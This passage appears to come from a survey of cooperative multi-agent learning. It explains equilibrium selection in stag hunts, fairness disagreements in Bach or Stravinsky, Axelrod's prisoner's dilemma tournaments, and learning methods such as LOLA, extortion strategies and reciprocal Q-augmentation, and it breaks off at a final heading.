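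Suppose that 70% of training runs produce agents that always hunt stag, and the rest produce agents that always hunt hare. Stag hunters score better in self-play, earning 4 with their training partners while hare hunters earn 3. With partners drawn at random from all the runs, stag hunters earn only 2.8 on average, less than the hare hunters, who still earn 3.

### Which equilibrium learning agents reach

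*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) explains the outcome of learning with a simple model. Each player starts with a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt stag, chooses the best response, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. Stag is the best response when the belief is above a threshold. If both beliefs start above it, both players hunt stag and grow more confident, while if both start below it, they hunt hare and grow more doubtful. Otherwise the result depends on who changes their mind first. With a threshold of 3/4 and starting beliefs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both start above it one time in 16 and below it nine times in 16.

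Policy gradient, a standard learning method that repeatedly raises the probability of actions that earn more, has a similar difficulty. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proved an upper limit on its chance of reaching joint stag from a random start. For the payoffs above, the limit is 7/16, the chance that at least one player starts above the threshold. In their experiments, a lone stag hunter lost between 5 and 100 points, and over that range the limit falls from about 27% to 2%. The agents rarely reached joint stag, and did so less often as the loss grew. Learners can do much better when the risk is moderate. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, where the threshold was 1/2, most pairings settled on stag.

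An agent's attitude to risk also affects which equilibrium it reaches. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion in a longer stag hunt. The most cautious pairs settled on hare and earned about 20 points as a team, while bolder pairs reached stag and earned about 60. When a partner began to act erratically, the cautious agents kept most of their score and the bold ones lost a large share of theirs. Comparing the shares lost makes caution look better than it is, because a bold pair would have to lose two-thirds of its score before it did worse than a cautious pair at its best. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that risk-seeking learners tend towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium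 and risk-averse learners towards the one with the best worst case.

### Prosocial training

A prosocial agent maximises the average of both players' rewards instead of its own. For such an agent, hunting stag alone is worth 1.5, because the partner's 3 counts for half. Hunting hare while the partner hunts stag is also worth 1.5, because the partner gets nothing. Stag is then the better choice if

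$$4p + 1.5(1-p) > 1.5p + 3(1-p),$$

that is, if $p$ is above 3/8, half the original threshold. With starting beliefs drawn uniformly as before, the model of Peysakhovich and Lerer gives these chances:

| Pair | Both start above their thresholds and reach stag | Both start below and reach hare | Depends on how they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% | 56% |
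| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making either player more prosocial provably enlarges the range of starting points that lead to both players hunting stag. An agent can therefore earn more for itself in the long run by caring about its partner's reward. In experiments with policy gradient, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two, though neither guaranteed success.

With more players, the benefit depended on who interacted with whom. When five agents were connected in a star, making only the central one prosocial greatly improved the group's chances, but when all five interacted with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In another game, five agents each chose how much effort to put into a project that was only as good as the smallest contribution. They coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

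Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested longer games on a five-by-five grid. In one, both agents get more reward if they wait for plants to ripen, but either can take a young plant first. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because agents moving at random often came across ripe plants and learned the benefit of waiting. It helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt. The stag follows the nearest agent, so an agent exploring at random usually meets it alone, gets hurt and learns to stay away, even if the agent is prosocial.

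All of these partners were learning at the same time as the prosocial agent, so it could change their behaviour, which it can't do with a stranger whose policy is fixed. If the stranger hunts stag half the time whatever the agent does, a prosocial agent that hunts stag earns 2 on average, while hunting hare would earn it 3. Hunting stag raises the partner's average from 1.5 to 3.5, so the pair gains but the agent loses. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend selfish play with partners that don't adapt enough.

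### Learning to recognise a cautious partner

Tang and colleagues found that sharing rewards was not enough in a longer game called Monster-Hunt. Two agents get 5 points each for catching a monster together, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is always worth 2. Their method, reward randomisation, trains agents in many versions of the game with randomly altered rewards, then tests the learned policies in the original. For example, joint hunting is easy to discover in a version with no penalty for meeting the monster alone. For the one-move stag hunt, they prove that training on $N$ random versions produces the joint-stag policy with probability at least $1-0.6^N$, which is above 99% for ten versions.

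The altered games also produce varied training partners. Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent with half of these partners and tested it with the rest. With a partner that sought joint hunts, it caught the monster jointly 21 times a game and ate three apples. With a partner that only ate apples, it made about three joint catches and ate 14 apples. It met the monster alone about twice a game or less with any type of partner.

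A harder test used Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by eating smaller cells and can hunt together or eat each other. Halfway through each game, the partner changed from cooperative to competitive, or the reverse. After a change to a competitive partner, the adaptive agent averaged 0.7, compared with 0.8 for an agent trained only to compete and −0.2 for one trained only to cooperate. After a change to a cooperative partner, the adaptive agent averaged 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the competitive agent and 3.6 for the cooperative one. The adaptive agent needs time to observe its partner, so the method cannot help in a stag hunt with only one move.

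Some learning rules, such as the one in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), favour joint stag without needing a varied set of partners. If all the players use this rule, they choose joint stag most of the time. That is useful to a designer who controls every player, but it does not guarantee joint stag with a new partner who learns differently.

### Bach or Stravinsky and the best plan for everybody

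In Bach or Stravinsky, meeting at a concert is worth 2 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other. Suppose the players cannot communicate, and both follow the same plan: go to your own favourite with probability $x$. The chance of meeting at a given player's favourite is $x(1-x)$, and the chance of meeting at the other's is the same, so each player earns on average

$$2x(1-x) + x(1-x) = 3x(1-x).$$

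This is highest at $x=1/2$, where each player expects 3/4. However, if the partner chooses with even odds, a player who always goes to their own favourite earns 1 on average, so each player gains by abandoning the plan, but if both do, they never meet.

For the plan to be an equilibrium, both concerts must earn the same against a partner who follows it. A player's favourite earns $2(1-x)$ and the other concert earns $x$, which are equal at $x=2/3$. Each player then expects only 2/3, less than the 1 she would get by always giving way to a partner who insists. A coin that both can see would solve the problem, if heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky:

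| Plan followed by both | Chance of meeting | Average for each player | Average for one who always goes to her favourite instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own favourite with probability 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Own favourite with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Follow a shared coin | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |

In a common-payoff game, the best plan for everybody is always an equilibrium. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved this for players in interchangeable roles who must all use the same policy. Suppose that, under some shared plan, one player could raise the common payoff by switching to some action. If every player shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ to that action, the chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is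 at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from joint ones, so the new plan is better for everybody and the original wasn't the best.

One of their examples has two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis score 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If both must use the same policy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either choice scores the same on average when the other taxi tosses a coin. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to games where actions are interchangeable too, as in the lever game.

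The proof fails in Bach or Stravinsky because the players' payoffs differ. Starting from even odds, a player who moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ towards her favourite gains $\varepsilon/2$, but if her partner makes the same move towards his own favourite, it lowers her payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. Even odds are the best plan for both players, but each can gain by departing from it alone.

This weakens the case for recommending one procedure to every designer, as other-play is recommended for common-payoff games. A designer of concert-going agents who expects the others to choose with even odds should build an agent that always goes to the concert it prefers. Designers who each look for a better equilibrium on their own can do even worse. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Both lose 10 if neither swerves, and if only one swerves,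 that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 on average. If each driver instead picks the equilibrium that suits him best, both drive straight on and lose 10.

### Disagreement over what is fair

A shared coin is an attractive solution when the two players' positions mirror each other. It becomes harder to defend if one concert is much better for one player than the other is for her partner. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use this version:

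| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants the largest total will choose Bach, which gives 5 rather than 4. Someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, which gives her 2 rather than 1. A third principle, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. It favours a coin toss between the concerts, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and so a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. All three principles are impartial, since each would lead to the same choice if the players changed places.

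Stastny and colleagues call such a game an asymmetric bargaining problem. It has several equilibria that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else, and the players rank them differently. Two firms might each train a negotiator to be fair, but the negotiators might still fail to agree because they learned different standards of fairness. Impartiality does rule out some demands. For example, no impartial principle favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. Which outcome has the larger total also depends on the units of payoff. If we triple the column player's payoffs, Stravinsky has the larger total, but Nash's principle still selects the coin flip.

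To test this, they trained pairs of agents and then swapped partners between runs. Some agents used a method called LOLA, which accounts for how a partner will learn from the agent's behaviour. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that learns one policy for cooperating according to a chosen standard of fairness and another for punishing partners who depart from it. In social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In bargaining problems, the tit-for-tat agents did somewhat worse with partners who had the same standard, and much worse with partners who had a different one. LOLA agents had no explicit standard, but those from separate runs settled on different concerts and so also failed to coordinate.

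The more complex bargaining problem was a game about collecting coins. Two agents can pick up a cooperation coin only by reaching it together, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Each can also pick up a disagreement coin of its own colour alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total, but a more equal division lets the disadvantaged agent take some of its own coins. In the results below, 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best score possible under one of the standards:

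| First agent's standard | Second: highest total | Second: more equal | Second: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| More equal | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents had different standards of fairness, the result was disastrous or harmless depending on which agent held which standard. The disastrous case presumably occurs when the disadvantaged agent takes what it considers a fair share and the other punishes it for cheating. If the advantaged agent is the one willing to share, neither has a reason to punish the other.

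The last row and column show the remedy Stastny and colleagues propose, a flexible agent with a set of acceptable standards. When its partner departs from the current standard, the agent checks whether another standard in the set would explain the behaviour. If so, it draws a new standard at random from the set. Otherwise, it punishes the partner. Making one agent flexible raised the worst score in the table from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

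An insistent partner can exploit a flexible agent, but two inflexible agents gain nothing from their disagreement. If the row player insists on Bach and the column player on Stravinsky, each as part of an equilibrium policy, the row player can earn at most 2 a round and the column player at most 1, which is no more than each would earn by giving way. If they punish each other, both can end up with far less.

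These agents knew each other's payoffs, and their designers listed the acceptable standards in advance. A real negotiator may have neither advantage, and its partner may have reasons to misrepresent its own preferences.

### Conventions in a population with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied a similar conflict among 24 agents on a grid with 685 berry plants in five colours. Each agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen much faster when many plants have the same colour, so all the agents benefit if they replant the field in any one colour. Replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents can also zap each other, which removes the target from the game for a while.

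When the field started all yellow, four equal groups with different favourites left it that way and ate as much as a population that all preferred yellow. When it started with equal numbers of each colour, the four groups kept replanting what the others had planted and ate little. A population with a single favourite did better, but its members stopped planting once about 58% of the plants were the same colour, since each would rather eat and leave the planting to others.

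With groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the population gradually moved towards red, the favourite of the largest group. Each group first planted its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to red. But when a minority of eight agents got a very high reward for their favourite, they moved the field towards it against a majority of 16. With equal groups, making one colour brighter was enough for that colour to spread. The brightness had no effect on the rewards, so it worked like the landmark in Schelling's meeting problem.

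The agents formed these conventions through long experience with the same population. Köster and colleagues also trained 12 neural networks and drew the 24 players from them at random for each game, so that the most common favourite colour varied. The agents could have learned to identify the colour with the most support and join in, but they didn't, and they could not switch conventions between games. A newcomer to such a population would have to learn its convention, because the others would not adjust.

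### Taking turns, announcing a choice and refusing to move

If two people play Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly, they can take turns and average 1.5 each per round. To start, both can choose at random with even odds until they pick the same concert, then alternate. On average, they miss each other once before they meet. People often end up taking turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with an equivalent game, in which two players had to choose different options and one option was better. Pairs took turns much more often when each could see the other approaching an option before either had committed. Artificial learners can also learn to take turns. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) reports that they did so sooner and more often when losses counted for more than gains.

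Taking turns requires a partner who remembers the last round and expects the favour to be returned. If one player alternates while the other always goes to her own favourite, they meet every second round. The player who alternates averages 0.5 and the other averages 1, so both would do better if the second player alternated too. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes strict alternation as unstable in finite games. This is less of a problem in Bach or Stravinsky, because a player who expects her partner to go to a particular concert has no reason to go elsewhere, even in the last round.

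Announcements help only if the partner has a reason to believe them. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who says she is going to the Bach concert has every reason to go if she expects to be believed. But the announcement favours whoever makes it first, and two simultaneous announcements can leave the players no closer to coordinating. In the stag hunt, a promise to hunt stag may be no evidence that the player will do so. In the version studied by Tang and colleagues, a hare is worth 3 if the partner hunts stag but only 1 if the partner also hunts hare. Even a player who intends to hunt hare therefore wants her partner to hunt stag, and would promise to hunt stag herself.

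A player can insist on her favourite concert without memory or shared language, but this works only if her partner gives way. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did well with partners who never changed their choice and poorly with partners who often chose the option they liked less. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of strangers always insist on their favourite concert, while the rest give way to insisters and take turns with one another. Ignoring the first few rounds, an insister averages $2(1-s)$, because two insisters go to different concerts and score nothing. An accommodating player averages $s + 1.5(1-s)$. Insisting therefore scores higher if fewer than a third of strangers insist, and accommodating scores higher if more than a third do.

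## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: cooperating without being exploited

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector gets the worst payoff in the game, whereas a player who gives way in Bach or Stravinsky still gets to a concert. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), an agent that meets strangers in games like this has to cooperate with partners who reciprocate, resist those who try to exploit it, and judge whom to trust. It can't do this in a single round. Over many rounds it can learn about its partner, but some partners will never cooperate again if it defects to test them.

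### One round and many rounds

Let $R$ be the reward each player gets when both cooperate and $P$ the punishment when both defect. If only one defects, that player gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the other gets the sucker's payoff $S$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$T > R > P > S \quad\text{and}\quad 2R > T + S.$$

The first condition makes the game a social dilemma in which defecting is the better choice in a single round, because $T>R$ and $P>S$. The second ensures that players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs used earlier, 5, 3, 1 and 0, satisfy the second condition because $2R=6$ is greater than $T+S=5$.

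Repetition does not help if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. The argument fails if the players never know whether they will meet again. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, writes $w$ for the weight of the next round relative to the current one. If $w$ is only the chance of another round, $w=0.9$ means ten rounds on average. Multiplying the discounted total by $1-w$ converts it to the scale of a single round, so a player who earns 3 points in every round gets a score of 3.

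Cooperating earns 3 against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 afterwards, which comes to $5(1-w)+w = 5-4w$, so cooperation is better if $w$ is above 1/2. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Alternating defection and cooperation against this partner earns $5/(1+w)$, which is more than 3 if $w$ is below 2/3. A forgiving partner therefore needs a longer future to deter defection.

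### How many reciprocators make cooperation worth trying

Axelrod proves that if the discount factor $w$ is high enough, no policy is best against every partner. The only best response to a constant defector is to defect from the start, while the best response to a partner who never forgives is never to defect first. The best opening move therefore depends on the partner, but the agent has to make that move before it has learned anything about them.

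In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can safely plan for the worst opponent. An agent that does so here will defect in every round, which guarantees it 1 and forfeits the 3 it could have had from a willing partner. How much it should risk depends on who is out there. With $w=0.9$, the two ways of playing earn:

| | Constant defector | Partner who never forgives |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy the partner | 0.9 | 3 |
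| Defect throughout | 1 | 1.4 |

Opening with cooperation costs 0.1 against the defector, and defecting costs 1.6 against the unforgiving partner. If a fraction $q$ of strangers are of the unforgiving type and the rest are constant defectors, cooperation pays when $1.6q > 0.1(1-q)$, that is, when more than 1 stranger in 17 is unforgiving. For other values of $w$, the two costs are $1-w$ and $4w-2$:

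| $w$ | Average number of rounds | Cost of trusting a defector | Cost of defecting on an unforgiving partner | Cooperation pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | never |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 1 in 197 |

A similar calculation by Axelrod gives a slightly lower threshold. He asks when a small cluster of tit-for-tat players will earn more than the large population of constant defectors around them. With $w=0.9$, the newcomers need only about 5% of their games (1 in 21) to be with one another. The threshold is lower because the defectors in his example hardly ever meet a newcomer and so average 1, whereas the defector in the table sometimes gets 5 from a trusting partner. The difference is large at $w=0.5$, where his newcomers need only a fifth of their games to be with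 one another, while an agent that meets the same mixture of strangers whether it cooperates or defects never gains by cooperating.

### Two computer tournaments

Axelrod tested strategies against strangers by inviting people to submit programs for the repeated game. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played one another, and tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. He published the results, invited new entries and received 62. This time the entrants no longer knew how long the games would last. Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

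Tit for tat defects only after its partner has, so it always finishes a match level or slightly behind. It still won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, because most partners ended up cooperating with it. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving at once, and being easy for a partner to understand.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made it clearer how far the second tournament's result depended on the other entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, they got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won another 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but has ways to break out of a run of mutual retaliation. Every 25 rounds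 it also checks whether its partner seems to be moving at random or mostly defecting, and if so it starts defecting itself.

The field suited tit for tat because many people, knowing of its success in the first tournament, had designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. On average the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues then added up to four of 209 newer strategies to the original field, in every possible combination. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

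Tit for tat did worse when the set of competitors changed more. In a tournament with all 272 strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of the strategies that ranked higher came from automatic optimisation rather than a human designer. These strategies cooperated with one another but exploited weaker programs, and tit for tat never exploits other programs.

Mistakes hurt tit for tat too. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident changes the pattern. In a long enough game they average 2.25, the same as two players who toss coins, however rare the accidents are. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all moves in the original tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program came only tenth but still did better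 than tit for tat. They say this test is a little unfair, since the people who wrote the programs would probably have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

### Three requirements for a learner

If no policy is best against everyone, a designer has to decide what to ask for instead. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for an agent that learns during a long repeated game. Each sets a level that the agent's average payoff must come within $\varepsilon$ of, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a learning period that does not grow too fast as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink:

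| Requirement | Partner | Level to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted optimality | Any member of a class the designer has chosen | The best response to that partner |
| Compatibility | A copy of the agent | The agent's lowest payoff in any efficient equilibrium |
| Safety | Anyone | The most that a player can guarantee |

An equilibrium is efficient here if no other equilibrium gives one player more without giving the other less. The only equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma has a payoff of 1, so the second requirement is very easy to meet unless it also covers the equilibria of the repeated game, which include mutual cooperation.

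Tit for tat does well by this standard. It averages 3 with a copy of itself, and in a long game no partner can push its average noticeably below 1. It fails the first requirement if the target class includes partners who ignore what the agent does. With a partner who chooses each move by coin toss, tit for tat averages 2.25, while constant defection would average 3.

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm has the opposite weakness. Its target class consists of stationary partners, who choose each action with the same probability in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to any such partner is to defect.

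No-regret learning, a popular alternative standard, leads to the same result. A no-regret learner must do at least as well, on average, as the best fixed action would have done against the moves its partner actually made. Suppose the partner plays tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates sees only cooperation. Defecting against those moves would have earned 5 a round instead of 3, so the agent has a regret of 2 a round. An agent that always defects sees defection in every round after the first. It earns only about 1 a round but has no regret, because no other action would have done better against those moves. The calculation treats the partner's moves as fixed, even though the agent's own defections caused the partner to defect.

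Powers and Shoham's follow-up, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the target class to partners whose choices depend on the last few rounds, which includes tit for tat. No learner can play a best response to every partner in this wider class. Suppose a partner either cooperates unconditionally or never forgives a defection. Both kinds cooperate for as long as the agent does, so the agent can tell them apart only by defecting, after which the unforgiving partner will never cooperate again.

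With discounting, we can work out when the test is worthwhile. At $w=0.9$, defecting throughout gains 2 against an unconditional cooperator and loses 1.6 against an unforgiving partner, so it is worthwhile if more than 4 in 9 of these partners are unconditional cooperators. The agent risks much less if the other partners play tit for tat, because it can defect once, cooperate in the second round, and then exploit anyone who did not retaliate. This loses 0.07 against a tit-for-tat partner and gains 1.82 against an unconditional cooperator, so it is worthwhile if more than 1 partner in 27 is an unconditional cooperator. Forgiveness lets a pair recover from a mistake, but it also reduces what an agent loses by testing for partners it can exploit.

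Powers and Shoham suggest two ways around the difficulty. The designer can exclude unforgiving partners from the target class, or require only that the agent earn the best average payoff still available after its first moves. Learning may still take a very long time, because the number of histories to try grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory. A partner who forgives only one time in a thousand also looks like a constant defector for about a thousand rounds.

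Their new algorithm, Manipulator, begins by offering a deal that is good for both players and punishing departures from it. If the partner appears to follow a rule with a short memory, Manipulator learns a best response to that rule. If its payoff falls below the safe level, it plays for safety. In games of 200,000 rounds, it scored highest of all the algorithms tested when each played a copy of itself, and it did best in nearly every kind of game against a mix of algorithms. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather did better. Godfather only makes the offer and punishes refusals, without ever experimenting, so its demand is clearer to partners, and it waits longer for them to give in.

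### Why independent learners drift to defection

Most reinforcement learners have no such plan. Each one adjusts its policy to earn more and treats the other players as part of the environment. If a partner cooperates with probability $c$ after the agent has cooperated and $d$ after it has defected, then in the long run always cooperating earns $3c$ and always defecting earns $1+4d$. An untrained partner responds to both in the same way, for example with $c=d=1/2$, so cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. Even if the partner always rewards cooperation ($c=1$), the agent gains by cooperating only if $d$ is below 1/2. An agent therefore learns to cooperate only with a partner who already reciprocates. But the partner is also learning, from an equally untrained agent, that defection earns more, so it stops cooperating before there is anything to reciprocate.

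In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on a repeated dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays a total of 6 a round and mutual defection pays 2. The pairs ended up earning exactly 2 a round, which is a typical result.

### Anticipating how the partner will learn

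Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) tries to escape this by taking the partner's next lesson into account. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that define the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected returns. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

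where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that an ordinary learner with learning rate $\eta$ would take next. That step depends on $\theta_1$. If the agent punishes defection, its partner's next step will be towards cooperation, and the formula gives the agent credit for this.

LOLA makes a strong assumption about the partner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that it requires knowing the partner's learning rule, and that it becomes inconsistent if the partner also uses LOLA, because each player then mistakes the other for an ordinary learner. A partner who has finished learning will not take the predicted learning step. Other methods train an agent over a period long enough to include many of its partner's updates. They don't require the formula for those updates, but they do require one player to learn fast and the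 other slowly.

The best way to treat a fast learner turns out to be extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player of the repeated dilemma can fix the ratio between the two players' gains without the partner's consent. One such policy looks only at the last round:

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| The extortioner cooperated and the partner defected | 1/2 |
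| The extortioner defected and the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In a long game, whatever the partner does, the extortioner's average payoff is three times as far above 1 as the partner's. The partner can earn more only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's average by three times as much. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while the partner averages 1.91. The partner would average only 1 by always defecting, so a simple learner learns to cooperate.

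Two extortioners of this kind average only 1 each when they play each other, because each one's gain over 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if neither gains anything. But in an earlier account by Meulemans and others, which Weis and colleagues build on, mutual extortion leads to cooperation because the extortioners are still learning. Each pressures the other to cooperate more, and both respond by doing so.

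### Learning about the partner during the game

Weis and colleagues wanted to produce these dynamics without telling any agent how its partner learns. They used games of 100 rounds in which each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Their agents were recurrent neural networks, which receive the whole history of the game so far. These networks can change their behaviour during a game while their weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning.

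Each agent played half its training games with another learning agent and half with a randomly generated simple partner. A simple partner had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

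They tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other, which they call predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each action, and then chooses with probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto p(a\mid x)\,e^{\beta \hat Q(x,a)},$$

where $x$ is the history so far, $p$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, $\hat Q$ is the average return in the simulations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the simulations count. The program then retrains the network on the games that result. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

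Two further experiments each removed one part of the setup. In the first, the agent was told at the start of each game whether its partner was another learner and, if not, the simple partner's five numbers. In the second, the agents trained without the simple partners. In both experiments, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other.

The first result is more surprising because extra information made the agents worse off. An agent that knows it has met another learner presumably doesn't need to study its partner's moves. It can keep a separate, fixed way of playing with learners, and a partner who doesn't adapt can't be pressured into cooperating. The second experiment is slightly harder to interpret for the predictive agents because Weis and colleagues also removed the simple partners from the games used to prepare the network. But the A2C agents, which had no such preparation,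 also defected.

To examine how cooperation arises, they then went through the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only with simple partners. It learned to recognise a partner's policy within a game and to move towards the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by playing so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms.
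3. They trained two of these extortioners together. Within each game, each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, and the changes to their weights then reinforced this from game to game.

With the predictive method, the extortioner in the second stage earned about 0.9 a round. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, more than the 1 from full mutual cooperation, although its play was irregular and may have exploited a peculiarity of the frozen network. In the third stage, some pairs of A2C agents cooperated for a while and then went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The mixed pool seems to prevent this by keeping the agents adaptable, because half their partners are still strangers whose strategies they have to infer.

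In Overcooked, training with a varied pool of partners prepared an agent for more of the situations that a stranger might create. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a varied pool also changes how the learners treat one another. But the learners that cooperated had trained in the same pool, so the result is better evidence about how cooperation can begin than about how these agents would fare with a learner from elsewhere. The strangers they did have to handle were the simple partners, and it made sense to defect on most of them. Early in training, the agents were already defecting heavily on partners who did not play something like tit for tat.

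### Teaching a partner who is still learning

The agents that Morri and colleagues designed put pressure on a partner more directly. Each agent has a cooperative policy and a punishing one, and it learns both without ever seeing its partner's rewards. It estimates them by imagining itself in the partner's seat. If $Q(a,b)$ is the return the agent expects when it plays $a$ and its partner plays $b$, the cooperative policy aims for a high value of

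$$Q(a,b)+\alpha\,Q(\hat b,a),$$

where $\hat b$ is the partner's predicted reply to $a$ and $\alpha$ is the weight on the partner's interests. The punishing policy subtracts the second term instead of adding it. The method therefore assumes that the partner wants much the same things. It still worked when one player's payoffs were different numbers in the same order, but in Bach or Stravinsky it would lead a lover of Bach to conclude that her partner prefers Bach too.

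An agent that used only the cooperative policy was easily exploited by a PPO learner, averaging 0.7 a round while the learner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch between cooperating and punishing. It keeps a running total of how much its partner's actions have reduced its payoff, compared with a cooperative partner's actions. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to cooperation. With this agent as its partner, the PPO learner learned to cooperate almost always, and the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6.

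In one version of the experiment, the agent had trained only with copies of itself, and its policies were frozen before it met the PPO learner. The learner was therefore a new partner, yet the agent still taught it to cooperate. The result was the same in another version, where both agents learned at the same time. Teaching a partner this way takes many games, though, and works only if the partner is still learning. Punishment was also less useful in a simulated world where the main difficulty was dividing up the work, and the purely cooperative agent achieved the higher total there.

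### Leaving a partner who defects

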